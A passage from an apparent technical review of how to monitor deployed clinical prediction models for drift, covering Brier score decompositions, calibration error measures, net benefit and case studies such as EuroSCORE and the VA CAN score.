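This happens with any forecast below 50%. The expected Brier score of a forecast x is x² + p(1 − 2x), so when x is below 0.5, the score falls as the true risk p falls. Log loss behaves the same way. If the event stopped happening, the system that predicts 10% would reach its best possible Brier score, 0.01, although every warning it gave would be false. If the base rate rose to 15%, the Brier score would worsen to 0.13, even though the reliability term would again be 0.0025. An alarm triggered by a rising Brier score would therefore detect the underestimate but not the overestimate.

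The direction reverses for forecasts above 50%. A language model that is 90% confident in its answers gets a worse Brier score when its accuracy falls, which is how an operator would want the score to behave.

A skill score corrects for the base rate by comparing the system with a constant forecast:

skill = 1 − (system's score / score of a constant forecast at the current base rate)

A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the constant forecast. Van Calster and colleagues call the Brier version the scaled Brier score. In the table, skill turns negative when the base rate falls, because a constant forecast of 5% would now do better than the system. The team must recalculate the constant forecast's score for each period. If it keeps dividing by the original 0.09, it will report a skill of +0.44 instead.

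The next table applies these measures to the hospital model, with the same changes as before.

| What changes | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0768 | 0 | 0.0132 | 0.0900 | 0.147 |
| Base rate falls from 10% to 6% | 0.0530 | 0.0023 | 0.0057 | 0.0564 | 0.060 |
| Everyone's odds fall by 43% | 0.0562 | 0.0026 | 0.0063 | 0.0600 | 0.063 |
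| All predictors weaken by 30% | 0.0851 | 0.0013 | 0.0062 | 0.0900 | 0.054 |
| Medium and high groups change places | 0.0828 | 0.0038 | 0.0110 | 0.0900 | 0.080 |
| High-risk patients go elsewhere | 0.0587 | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0622 | 0.057 |
| Half of high-risk patients look low-risk | 0.0833 | 0.0004 | 0.0071 | 0.0900 | 0.075 |

The Brier score improves in three of the six changes, including both in which the model overestimates risk by more than half. Skill falls in all six, so it is the better warning sign. But skill can fall even when the model is not at fault, as when high-risk patients go elsewhere and every prediction is still correct. When the base rate falls to 6%, perfect recalibration would raise skill only from 0.060 to 0.102, not to the original 0.147, because the same ranking gives less resolution when events are rarer. The reliability term shows how much of the loss recalibration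 could recover.

### A decomposition without bins

Murphy's formula needs groups of cases with identical forecasts, but most models give almost every case a different probability. If each case forms its own group, the observed frequency in each group is always 0 or 1. Reliability then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, however good the model is. Analysts usually avoid this by putting similar forecasts into bins, but the results then depend on how they choose the bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the calibration of 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and the plots differed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins.

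They propose letting the data set the groups through isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the forecast rises. An algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each outcome as its own group. If a group has a higher event frequency than the next one up, it merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall. Each group's frequency then becomes the recalibrated prediction for its members. Three average scores give the new parts:

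- miscalibration = score of the original predictions − score of the recalibrated predictions
- discrimination = score of a constant forecast at the base rate − score of the recalibrated predictions
- uncertainty = score of that constant forecast

The original score equals miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. This holds for any proper scoring rule, and miscalibration and discrimination are never negative. For the Brier score, the three terms match those in Murphy's decomposition if the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts.

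In the clinic example, patients A to D came, E missed, F came, G missed, H came, and I and J missed. The algorithm merges E with F and G with H, and gives recalibrated predictions of 0 for A to D, 0.5 for E to H and 1 for I and J. These predictions have a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for a constant forecast of 40%.

| Part | Original | Odds doubled | Odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
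| Miscalibration | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Discrimination | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Changing the odds affects only the miscalibration term. The original predictions also have a miscalibration of 0.044, even though their O:E ratio is 1.00 and their calibration intercept is 0. With ten cases, the isotonic curve closely follows chance patterns, which inflates the term. A team should therefore compare periods with similar numbers of outcomes.

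The rain forecasts show how the parts of the score can guide a repair. The ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Its discrimination of 0.044 was the second best of the four methods that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared, but its miscalibration of 0.066 made the overall score poor. A statistically corrected version reduced miscalibration to 0.018 and the Brier score to 0.232, but discrimination also fell to 0.030. The corrected forecast was therefore worse at telling wet days from dry ones, which the Brier score alone would not have shown.

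### Problems with expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers more often report ECE, the average gap between confidence and observed frequency across bins. Its unit, percentage points of probability, is simple, but ECE is a poor basis for an alarm.

Errors inside a bin can cancel. When the hospital's medium-risk and high-risk groups change places, the model predicts 20% for patients whose true risk is 30%, and 40% for patients whose true risk is 25%. If one bin holds both groups, the model predicts 2,100 events in it and 2,100 occur, and the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.03.

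Narrower bins reduce cancellation but add noise, which pushes ECE up because ECE uses absolute gaps. A perfectly calibrated system that spreads its predictions evenly over ten bins will have an ECE of about 0.01 with 10,000 outcomes, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.10 with 100. On a dashboard, a week with few outcomes would therefore look like a loss of calibration. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) found in simulations that this bias is worse for better-calibrated models, which are the ones an operator would expect to have at launch.

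*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the squared version of ECE, however many outcomes it uses. A model with continuous outputs almost never gives the same probability twice, so the analyst has to assume that cases with similar predictions are miscalibrated to a similar degree.

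ECE also favours uninformative forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports these probabilities gets an ECE of at least 1/3 without bins, because each prediction is compared with a single outcome. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an ECE close to zero in a large sample. The paper also proves that replacing all predictions with their average never increases ECE, with or without bins, whatever the outcomes. The same is true of several newer measures. If the hospital replaced its model with a constant 10%, its ECE would be perfect and its AUROC would be 0.5.

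Researchers have proposed several replacements:

- Hartline and colleagues split the predictions into two bins at a random cut-off, square the total error in each bin and average over all cut-offs. Reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected result. This property does not automatically carry over to systems that choose among several answers. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that applying such a measure to the system's confidence in its chosen answer can again reward false reports.
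- Chatterjee and Barber sort cases by prediction, multiply each case's error (outcome minus prediction) by its neighbour's and average the products. If the model is calibrated, the products average out to about zero. If it overestimates risk in some range, neighbouring errors there tend to be negative together and their products positive. The method has no bins to choose, but its guarantee is loose. With 10,000 outcomes, it places the estimate within 0.031 of its expected value with 95% probability, whereas the twofold overestimate in the 5% example has a squared calibration error of only 0.0025. Actual errors will usually be smaller than this worst case.
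- Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a recalibration curve on some of the outcomes and measure on the rest how much it helps. Noise in the curve can then only lower the expected estimate. They tested this on 176 two-outcome classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. Most methods that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of their method. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

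The gain over a well-chosen ordinary ECE may be small. For the average absolute gap, Berta and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between their default method and an ECE with the same number of cases in each bin. And a constant forecast at the right base rate is calibrated, so with enough data it will do well on any sound measure of calibration. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab made the Brier score and log loss their main measures and ECE a secondary one.

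### Net benefit and the cost of decisions

A score can show that predictions have become worse without showing whether the decisions based on them have. Net benefit measures this at a chosen threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of cases

True positives are flagged cases that have the event, and false positives are flagged cases that don't. The weight t/(1 − t) is the same ratio of harm to benefit that the clinic based its threshold on. The two comparisons are acting on everyone and acting on no one, and the latter has a net benefit of zero.

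At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours among 894 women. Its net benefit was (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The difference is equivalent to finding 14 more malignant tumours per 1,000 women with no extra unnecessary surgery. ADNEX underestimated risk in these women, but it was still useful at that threshold.

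If the hospital treats every patient with a predicted risk of 30% or more, each unnecessary treatment has a weight of 3/7 in the net benefit. Before the base rate falls, the hospital treats 3,000 patients, of whom 1,200 would have the event, and the net benefit is (1,200 − 1,800 × 3/7)/30,000, or 0.014. Afterwards it treats 2,600, of whom 720 would have the event, and the net benefit is −0.003. By the hospital's own weighing of harm and benefit, treating nobody would now be better. Yet the AUROC is still 0.767, the Brier score has improved and the skill score is still positive. At a threshold of 10%, the same miscalibration would do no harm because it would not put any group on the wrong side of the threshold.

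Proper scoring rules are averages of such decision costs over many thresholds. At each threshold t, charge 2t for a false alarm and 2(1 − t) for a missed event. If the event does not happen, a forecast x causes a false alarm at every threshold below x, and the charges add up to

∫₀ˣ 2t dt = x²

If the event happens, the forecast misses it at every threshold above x, and the charges add up to

∫ₓ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − x)²

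The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain in their solar-flare paper that the log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Few users need every threshold. Van Calster and colleagues cite clinicians who would use ADNEX at thresholds between 5% and 40%, so 65% of the thresholds in its Brier score are irrelevant to them.

Flores and colleagues propose a log score that averages net benefit over only the plausible range of base rates. Experts set the ends of that range and the relative severity of different errors. The score is a single number in units of net benefit, so evaluators can compare a loss from miscalibration with a loss from poor ranking.

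### What the AUROC averages

The AUROC can also be interpreted as the average accuracy of a model's decisions. Flores and colleagues start with a calibrated model, adjust its probabilities to a new base rate with Bayes' rule, and measure its accuracy at a threshold of 50%. The AUROC equals this accuracy averaged over a range of base rates. This is a real argument for the AUROC, because accuracy at one base rate is a poor guide to performance at another.

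The average does not account for miscalibration in the deployed system. It also weights each base rate according to the model's own scores, so the AUROCs of two models average over different conditions. Finally, an operator cannot set the relative importance of false alarms and missed events separately from the base rate.

In a public sample of intensive-care records, Flores and colleagues found that predictions of in-hospital death had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for white patients, but were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The sample was too small to support conclusions about the full database, but it shows how comparing AUROCs can make a model look better for the group it serves less well.

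Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues reject this measure, partly because it depends on the base rate. This is a serious drawback for monitoring, since the measure would fall with the base rate even if the system ranked cases as well as before.

### A minimum set

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, recommends the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted probabilities for cases with and without the event. These measures are meant for validating a medical model. During monitoring, the base rate and the mix of cases change between measurements, so monitoring also needs measures that separate those changes from faults in the model. The following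 set, calculated for each period, would do this.

| Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Number of outcomes, base rate, mean prediction and O:E ratio | They need no bins and show at once whether risk is too high or too low overall. The base rate is also needed to interpret the Brier score. |
| Calibration slope and a smoothed calibration plot | They reveal errors that cancel in the O:E ratio, such as overestimates at high risk and underestimates at low risk. |
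| AUROC, with the value expected if the predictions were correct | It shows a loss of ranking, which recalibration cannot repair. The expected value shows whether a more uniform mix of cases explains the loss. |
| Brier score with its three parts, and skill against the current base rate | It is strictly proper and catches random errors that cancel in the O:E ratio. The parts show how much recalibration could recover. |
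| Net benefit at the thresholds in use, compared with acting on everyone and on no one | It shows whether decisions based on the system still do more good than harm. |
| Distribution of predictions for cases with and without the event | It can expose a broken input, for example when many cases with the event suddenly receive very low predictions. |

A team with few outcomes can start with the O:E ratio, because the gap between the base rate and the mean prediction can never exceed the average calibration error, as Afrin and Shihab show. A large gap therefore shows miscalibration, but a small one doesn't rule it out. A team that uses predictions only to rank cases, like the clinic that can make five calls, can prioritize the AUROC over the calibration measures. It should also report the share of events among the cases it selects, because the AUROC covers the whole ranking, including cases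 the team won't act on.

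## What happened to hospital prediction models over time

Few hospitals have tracked that full set of measures. But several health systems kept a model unchanged for years while recording each patient's outcome, and researchers have used those records to study how the model's performance changed. In the largest of these records, calibration failed while discrimination held steady. Other studies found that discrimination also fell, sometimes substantially.

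### Heart surgery in Britain and Ireland

EuroSCORE estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital after a heart operation. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, its developers built it in 1999 using data from 14,781 patients at 128 European centres. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how it performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

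| Measure | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| O:E ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

EuroSCORE predicted 37% more deaths than occurred at the start, and 2.7 times the actual number at the end. Its c-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85, with no downward trend.

Label shift alone cannot explain these figures, because it would have lowered EuroSCORE's average prediction slightly. The average instead rose by two percentage points, as surgeons operated on older patients and on more people who had recently had a heart attack. If the O:E ratio had stayed at 0.73, mortality among these sicker patients would have been about 5.6%, but it was half that. So covariate shift raised the predictions, while concept shift lowered the risk for patients with the same inputs. The two shifts may be connected, because better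 anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients.

*Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 2002 to 2016, reports the same divergence within age groups, so ageing does not account for the gap. Among patients aged 70 to 79, average predicted mortality rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while observed mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. Among those aged 80 and over, predicted mortality rose from 14.2% to 15.0% while observed mortality fell from 8.9% to 4.4%.

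The risk fell more for some patients than for others. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (2013), Hickey, Grant and colleagues let the weight of each risk factor change over time. The urgency of the operation kept roughly the same weight, but surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than the fixed model assumed. Uneven changes like these should also make the fixed model rank patients less accurately, but small ranking errors lower the c-statistic (AUROC) only slightly, which fits the fact that it did not decline.

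Hospitals also used EuroSCORE to judge surgical results, where the error could hide poor care. By the end of the period, a unit with an average mix of patients could have had a death rate of 5.6%, twice the national figure, and still have seemed better than expected.

EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2012. Its developers used data on 22,381 patients from 43 countries. In a later meta-analysis of 22 studies, its AUROC was 0.792, no higher than the original's had been in Britain and Ireland.

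### Seven kinds of model for the same patients

EuroSCORE is a simple formula, and a more flexible model might have lasted longer. Davis and colleagues tested this idea with records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs' national network of hospitals. They used admissions in 2003 to build seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and tested each on the next nine years of admissions. The methods ranged from logistic regression to random forests and neural networks.

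*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) reports that the models' c-statistics stayed near 0.75 while the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Every model came to overpredict risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

If a model had kept predicting 7.7% on average, the fall in incidence would have brought its O:E ratio to 0.81. That error is moderate compared with EuroSCORE's. A lower base rate also affects all seven models in much the same way, so it does not explain why some drifted further than others. Davis and colleagues found that the methods diverged when the relationships between predictors and kidney injury changed.

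*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018) repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days, using models built on 2006 admissions and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination again remained stable. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers both outcomes, found that changes in patient mix harmed the calibration of the random forest and the neural network less than that of most regressions.

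This is what we would expect from van Amsterdam's theory, because a flexible model can come closer to the correct probability for every input than a regression that misses curved relationships and interactions. But flexibility was not essential, since for mortality a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks its weights towards zero, drifted about as little as the random forest.

### A national risk score

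The Veterans Affairs health system also uses a prediction model, the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which estimates the risk that a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The system calculates the score weekly for more than five million people. In January 2019, it deployed version 2.5, a logistic regression trained on 2016 data. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to the records of every December from 2016 to 2020.

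| Scores from December | Average prediction | Observed within 90 days | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 1.02 |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 1.02 |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 1.00 |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 0.80 |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 0.80 |

Calibration was good for three years and then failed suddenly, while the AUROC stayed stable. The errors were largest among the veterans with the highest predicted risks. A proportional fall in risk would have this effect, because a fifth of a 20% risk is four percentage points, while a fifth of a 1% risk is only 0.2.

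Kolla and colleagues connect the change with the COVID-19 pandemic, but the dates suggest that it had other causes too. The 90 days that followed the December 2019 scores were mostly over before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals in mid-March 2020, and the largest fall had already happened by then. Kolla and colleagues also note that better data or new diagnostic criteria can change how often an outcome appears in the records.

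It is also unclear whether this was label shift or a fall in risk for similar patients. The steady average prediction suggests lower risk for similar patients, but it doesn't settle the question because, with outcomes this rare, label shift would have lowered the average by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The health system treats veterans with scores at or above the 90th percentile as high-risk, so it always flags about a tenth of them. The share of flagged veterans who went on to have the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and Kolla and colleagues estimate that the score produced 18,288 more false positives in the last year than it would have at the original rate. The share fell because the outcome had become rarer rather than because the ranking had worsened, since the flagged group included 48% of all veterans with the outcome in both the first year and the last. Recalibrating the probabilities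 would not change whom the system flags, because it flags veterans by rank.

Accuracy was even less informative. It was 89.87% in both the first year and the last, because the loss of true positives matched the gain in true negatives.

### Four deployed systems in one organisation

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which metric fails first. Kopanitsa followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which their models, inputs and decision thresholds stayed the same. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics. System D uses measurements from CT and MR scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days.

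The table gives three values for each measure: before deployment, in the first six months and afterwards.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

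In the first six months, the calibration slope fell by 0.11 on average and the AUROC by 0.02. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration failed earlier than discrimination, and found the same pattern when the early phase was defined as three or nine months. But the two averages do not prove that calibration failed first, because the measures have different scales, and a drop of 0.11 in slope is not five times as serious as a drop of 0.02 in AUROC.

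Dividing each early change by its standard error, which can be estimated from the published confidence intervals, makes the two easier to compare. Results above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| System | Early change in slope, in standard errors | Early change in AUROC, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| D | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Systems A and B clearly support Kopanitsa's conclusion, C supports it weakly, and D does not support it. System D's loss of discrimination was at least as clear as its change in slope, and an operator who watched only the slope might have dismissed the problem as noise.

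If the slope had fallen only because every predictor became equally less informative, AUROC would eventually have dropped to about 0.74 for System A and 0.82 for System D, assuming normally distributed scores. System A's actual AUROC was higher, at 0.78, but System D's was lower, at 0.79, so System D had probably lost some of its ability to rank patients.

Label shift is unlikely to be the main cause in any of the four systems, because the share of patients with the outcome was almost constant. It stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% for System A and between 11.5% and 12.0% for System D. Kopanitsa found that the decline in slope was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients.

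The intercepts are harder to interpret because Kopanitsa does not specify how it calculated them. If Kopanitsa fixed the slope at 1, System A's final intercept of −0.36 would mean that a patient with a predicted risk of 9% had a true risk of about 6.5%. If Kopanitsa fitted the intercept and slope together, the same patient's true risk would be about 12%. Calibration failed in both cases, but the system would have overestimated risk for typical patients in the first and underestimated it in the second.

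These results come from one author and one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot compare these results with other evaluations of the same products. Some of the early decline may reflect the move from validation data to live data rather than the passage of time, but that would not explain why the slope and the AUROC kept falling after the first six months in all four systems.

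### When a calibration shift does not change decisions

Miscalibration does not always matter in practice. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built separate models for two German hospitals to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. Hospital M, a community hospital, provided about 190,000 cases, and hospital H, which specialises in heart disease and diabetes, provided about 181,000. The researchers, several of whom work for the health software company Dedalus, trained the models on earlier records and tested them on later ones, up to 2021.

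AUROCs did not differ significantly between years for any condition at either hospital. But the calibration curves for delirium and sepsis at hospital M shifted at higher predicted risks, and the sepsis curve at hospital H shifted slightly. The curves for kidney injury were stable.

The expected calibration error did not clearly rise, even where the curves had moved. This is probably partly because the researchers put the same number of cases in each bin, and only about 2% of patients at hospital M had delirium or sepsis. Most bins would therefore hold only low-risk patients, and the few patients with high predictions would have little effect on the average.

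One possible cause is a change in the outcome labels. The labels for delirium and sepsis came from diagnosis codes that staff assigned at discharge, whereas those for kidney injury came from a standard definition based on laboratory values. A change in coding practice would be concept shift in the recorded outcome. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They did rule out dataset size and incidence as causes, because reducing either one in the kidney-injury data did not produce a shift.

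The study found no significant change in net benefit at the thresholds of interest and concluded that the models remained as useful as before. A rise in alerts at hospital M complicates this conclusion. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the incidence of sepsis was 1.7% in both years. That is 53 more alerts per 1,000 patients, nearly all of them false alarms.

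This increase barely lowers net benefit because the alert threshold for sepsis was very low, at 2.67%. At that threshold, 36 false alarms count as much as one missed case, so 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients lower net benefit only as much as about 1.5 missed cases would. Nurses who respond to the alerts might weigh them differently. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also adjusted the data to give every year the same incidence before comparing net benefit, which made the years comparable but excluded any harm from a changing base rate.

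The study also simulated deployment with past records, so it cannot show how staff would have responded to the extra alerts. It does show that when the calibration curve shifts, a hospital needs to check the model at the threshold that triggers action before deciding to change it.

### Models that lost discrimination

The largest loss of discrimination in these studies occurred in a sepsis model. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) used a public dataset of hospital records to build models like those sold by Dascena and Epic. One of them, a recurrent neural network (a model that processes data in time order) with inputs based on Epic's, fell from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, when it ranked patients little better than chance. The model was a replica, so the result does not show how Epic's own product performed.

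In *Strategies to Mitigate Model Drift of a Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained six models to predict acute kidney injury on 2019 admissions to a hospital in Sichuan, China, and tested them on the next two years. The incidence of kidney injury was between 5.6% and 5.8% each year. The table gives the c-statistics of four of the models. ATRN and ATCN find patterns in how a patient's results change from day to day by using attention, a method that lets a network weight some measurements more than others.

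| Model | 2019, internal test | First half of 2020 | Second half of 2020 | First half of 2021 | Second half of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATRN | 0.928 | 0.856 | 0.822 | 0.795 | 0.776 |
| ATCN | 0.919 | 0.832 | 0.815 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.945 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.791 | 0.780 | 0.796 | 0.828 |

By the end of 2021, both attention models ranked patients worse than logistic regression did, even though logistic regression had started about 0.10 lower. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the attention models' dependence on patterns over time.

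The table suggests two different problems. ATRN lost another 0.08 after its first test on new patients, which looks like a gradual decline as conditions changed. The recurrent network lost 0.19 at once and then stayed level for two years, which fits a model that had learned peculiarities of its training data and so had an inflated internal result from the start. Xu and colleagues oversampled the rarer kidney-injury cases, which may have contributed, because copies of the same case inflate the internal result if they reach both the training and test data.

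These results cannot show whether calibration or discrimination failed first, because Xu and colleagues used recall, the share of kidney-injury cases that a model flags, as their measure of calibration. Recall depends on how the model ranks patients and on the threshold for flagging them, so it does not measure calibration.

*Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 1.1 million patients in England to evaluate models that predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years. The models ranged from established risk scores such as QRISK3 to BEHRT, a deep learning model that processes a patient's entire medical history in order. The researchers trained them on patients whose follow-up began in 2000 or earlier and tested them on patients from each year up to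 2010.

Every model's AUROC fell as the time since the training period grew, and calibration also worsened. Calibration was worst for heart failure, the condition whose incidence had changed most, which suggests that label shift was the cause. Most inputs had changed little, so Li and colleagues suspect that concept shift caused the fall in AUROC.

When the researchers retrained the models on more recent patients, the AUROC varied by less than 2% between test years, but calibration hardly improved. Five-year outcomes are known only after five years, so even the newest training data reflected an old base rate.

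### How far the evidence supports "calibration first"

The table gives the most plausible mechanism for each set of models whose order of failure the studies can help to establish.

| Models | What failed first | Most plausible mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE | Calibration | Sicker patients, and lower risk for patients with the same inputs |
| Veterans Affairs kidney-injury models | Calibration | Falling incidence, with changed predictor effects in some years |
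| CAN score | Calibration | Sudden fall in the outcome rate |
| Systems A and B | Calibration | Missing and late inputs |
| System C | Probably calibration | Missing inputs |
| System D | Both together, or discrimination | Changes in which inputs were available |
| Delirium and sepsis models at hospital M | Calibration | Possibly changes in diagnosis coding |
| English cardiovascular models | Both declined, order unclear | Changing incidence and changed predictor effects |

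Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to changes over time and between places. This describes what has usually happened in the hospital records, but much of the evidence comes from three cases in which the outcome rate fell between the start and end of the study, by 32% for EuroSCORE, 19% for the kidney-injury models and 21% for the CAN score. These cases therefore confirm the pattern for a falling outcome rate but do not show that it holds for other kinds of change.

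Systems A and B are small but important, because their calibration failed first while the outcome rate was nearly constant. Their results are also among the hardest to check independently.

The type of model does not reliably predict the order either. Several neural networks that used detailed records lost discrimination, but the German hospital models were of the same kind and their AUROCs stayed stable. The simple risk scores in the English study also lost discrimination. A hospital therefore cannot infer from a model's design that it is safe to ignore one of the two metrics.

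## How many outcomes it takes to detect a change, and how to test repeatedly

In most of the hospital records where the order is clear, calibration failed first. Calibration may have changed earlier, or its change may only have been easier to distinguish from chance. Standard errors help separate these explanations.

### The change seen first may not have happened first

Suppose a team has 2,000 cases with known outcomes, a base rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.80. That gives n₁ = 200 cases with the event and n₀ = 1,800 without it. The Hanley-McNeil formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC of A:

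SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

The numerator is 0.16 + 199 × 0.0267 + 1,799 × 0.0711, or 133.4. Dividing by 360,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.019, so a drop in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.78 is about one standard error. Chance alone produces a difference at least that large in about 30% of samples.

If the predictions are correct, the standard error of the O:E ratio is

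SE = √(sum of p(1 − p)) / E

where p is each predicted probability and E is their sum. If every patient has a 10% risk, this is √180/200, or 0.067. (With predictions as varied as an AUROC of 0.80 implies, it is slightly smaller, about 0.062.) If 160 events occur where the model predicted 200, the ratio is 0.80, about three standard errors from 1. Chance produces a gap that large in about 0.3% of samples.

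Suppose that both changes happened on the same day and that 2,000 outcomes arrive each month. The team could see the calibration failure after one month. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so the drop in AUROC would not reach three standard errors until about 16,700 outcomes had arrived, which would take more than eight months. In the team's records, calibration would appear to have failed first. The eight-month estimate also assumes that the team knows the original AUROC exactly. If it estimated that figure from 2,000 cases, the uncertainty in the starting value alone could hide a drop of 0.02.

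The number of standard errors does not measure how much a change matters either. As with the clinic's reminder calls, the overestimate matters little if the team only ranks cases, but it may do more harm than the drop in AUROC if the team uses a threshold to decide when to act.

A change in the O:E ratio is much easier to detect than a change in the calibration slope. Suppose the AUROC fell to 0.78 because every predictor had weakened equally. With normally distributed scores, the slope would fall to about 0.90. Its standard error with 2,000 cases is about 0.074, so the change would be 1.3 standard errors, only slightly clearer than the drop in AUROC. The O:E ratio would stay at 1.

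Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, measured how much of the movement in a monthly AUROC chart can occur without any change in the model's calibration slope. Xu studied models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early, using a sample of 20,000 loans each month. Xu kept each month's loans and number of early repayments, but repeatedly simulated which loans were repaid early, as if the calibration slope had never changed. For a model retrained every year, these simulations reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUROC between 2004 and 2015 and 70% between 2016 and 2025, though with wide confidence intervals. They reproduced only 38% and 47% of the variance in the slope over the same periods. In these data, a movement in the slope was therefore better evidence of a real change than a movement in the AUROC.

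### What each measure demands

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many patients a hospital would need to re-test a model that predicts deterioration in people admitted with COVID-19. The event rate was 43% and the expected AUROC was 0.77.

| Measure | Target width of 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.10 | 347 | 149 |
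| O:E ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 | 408 |

The AUROC seems to need the fewest patients, but only because its target interval is wide. An interval of 0.10 extends 0.05 either side of the estimate, which is narrow enough to judge whether a model is any good but too wide to detect a drop of 0.02. An interval of 0.04 would need about 2,200 patients. Narrowing the slope's interval from 0.30 to 0.20 raises its requirement from 949 patients to 2,137.

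A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 events and 100 non-events. *External validation of clinical prediction models* tested this rule by simulation for a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg. With 100 events, the confidence interval was on average 0.09 wide for the AUROC but 0.46 wide for the calibration slope, so a perfectly calibrated model, whose true slope is 1, could easily appear to have a slope of 0.8. With 200 events, the slope's interval was still 0.33 wide.

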